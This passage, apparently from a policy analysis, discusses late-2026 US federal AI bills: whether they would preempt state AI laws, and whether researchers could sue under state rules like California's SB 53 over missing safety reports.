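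Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unavailable ten days later. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The current bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

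Other proposals would also override state law. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would displace state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to National Law Review, Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That would end claims under those laws, but Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a negligence standard and a private right of action in the same bill.

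The bills that would widen private suits mostly concern people whom AI has already harmed. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes those suits as damages claims by people AI systems have harmed. The AI Civil Rights Act, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would let people sue over violations of its rules, including those on algorithmic discrimination. Neither bill is aimed at a researcher or watchdog who wants a missing safety report.

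A federal floor would help that researcher only if private enforcement counts as protection. Suppose California kept SB 53's duties as they are and let any person sue over a missing report. A developer would argue that the duties are no stronger than the federal ones, so the state law isn't "more protective". California would answer that a duty people can enforce protects them better than one they can't. The industry has a practical reason to resist that answer, because private suits would let judges in each state interpret the same duty differently. Keith (2026) reports, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, argued for a consistent national standard at a December panel. Congress could settle the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill that preserves state remedies as well as state duties.
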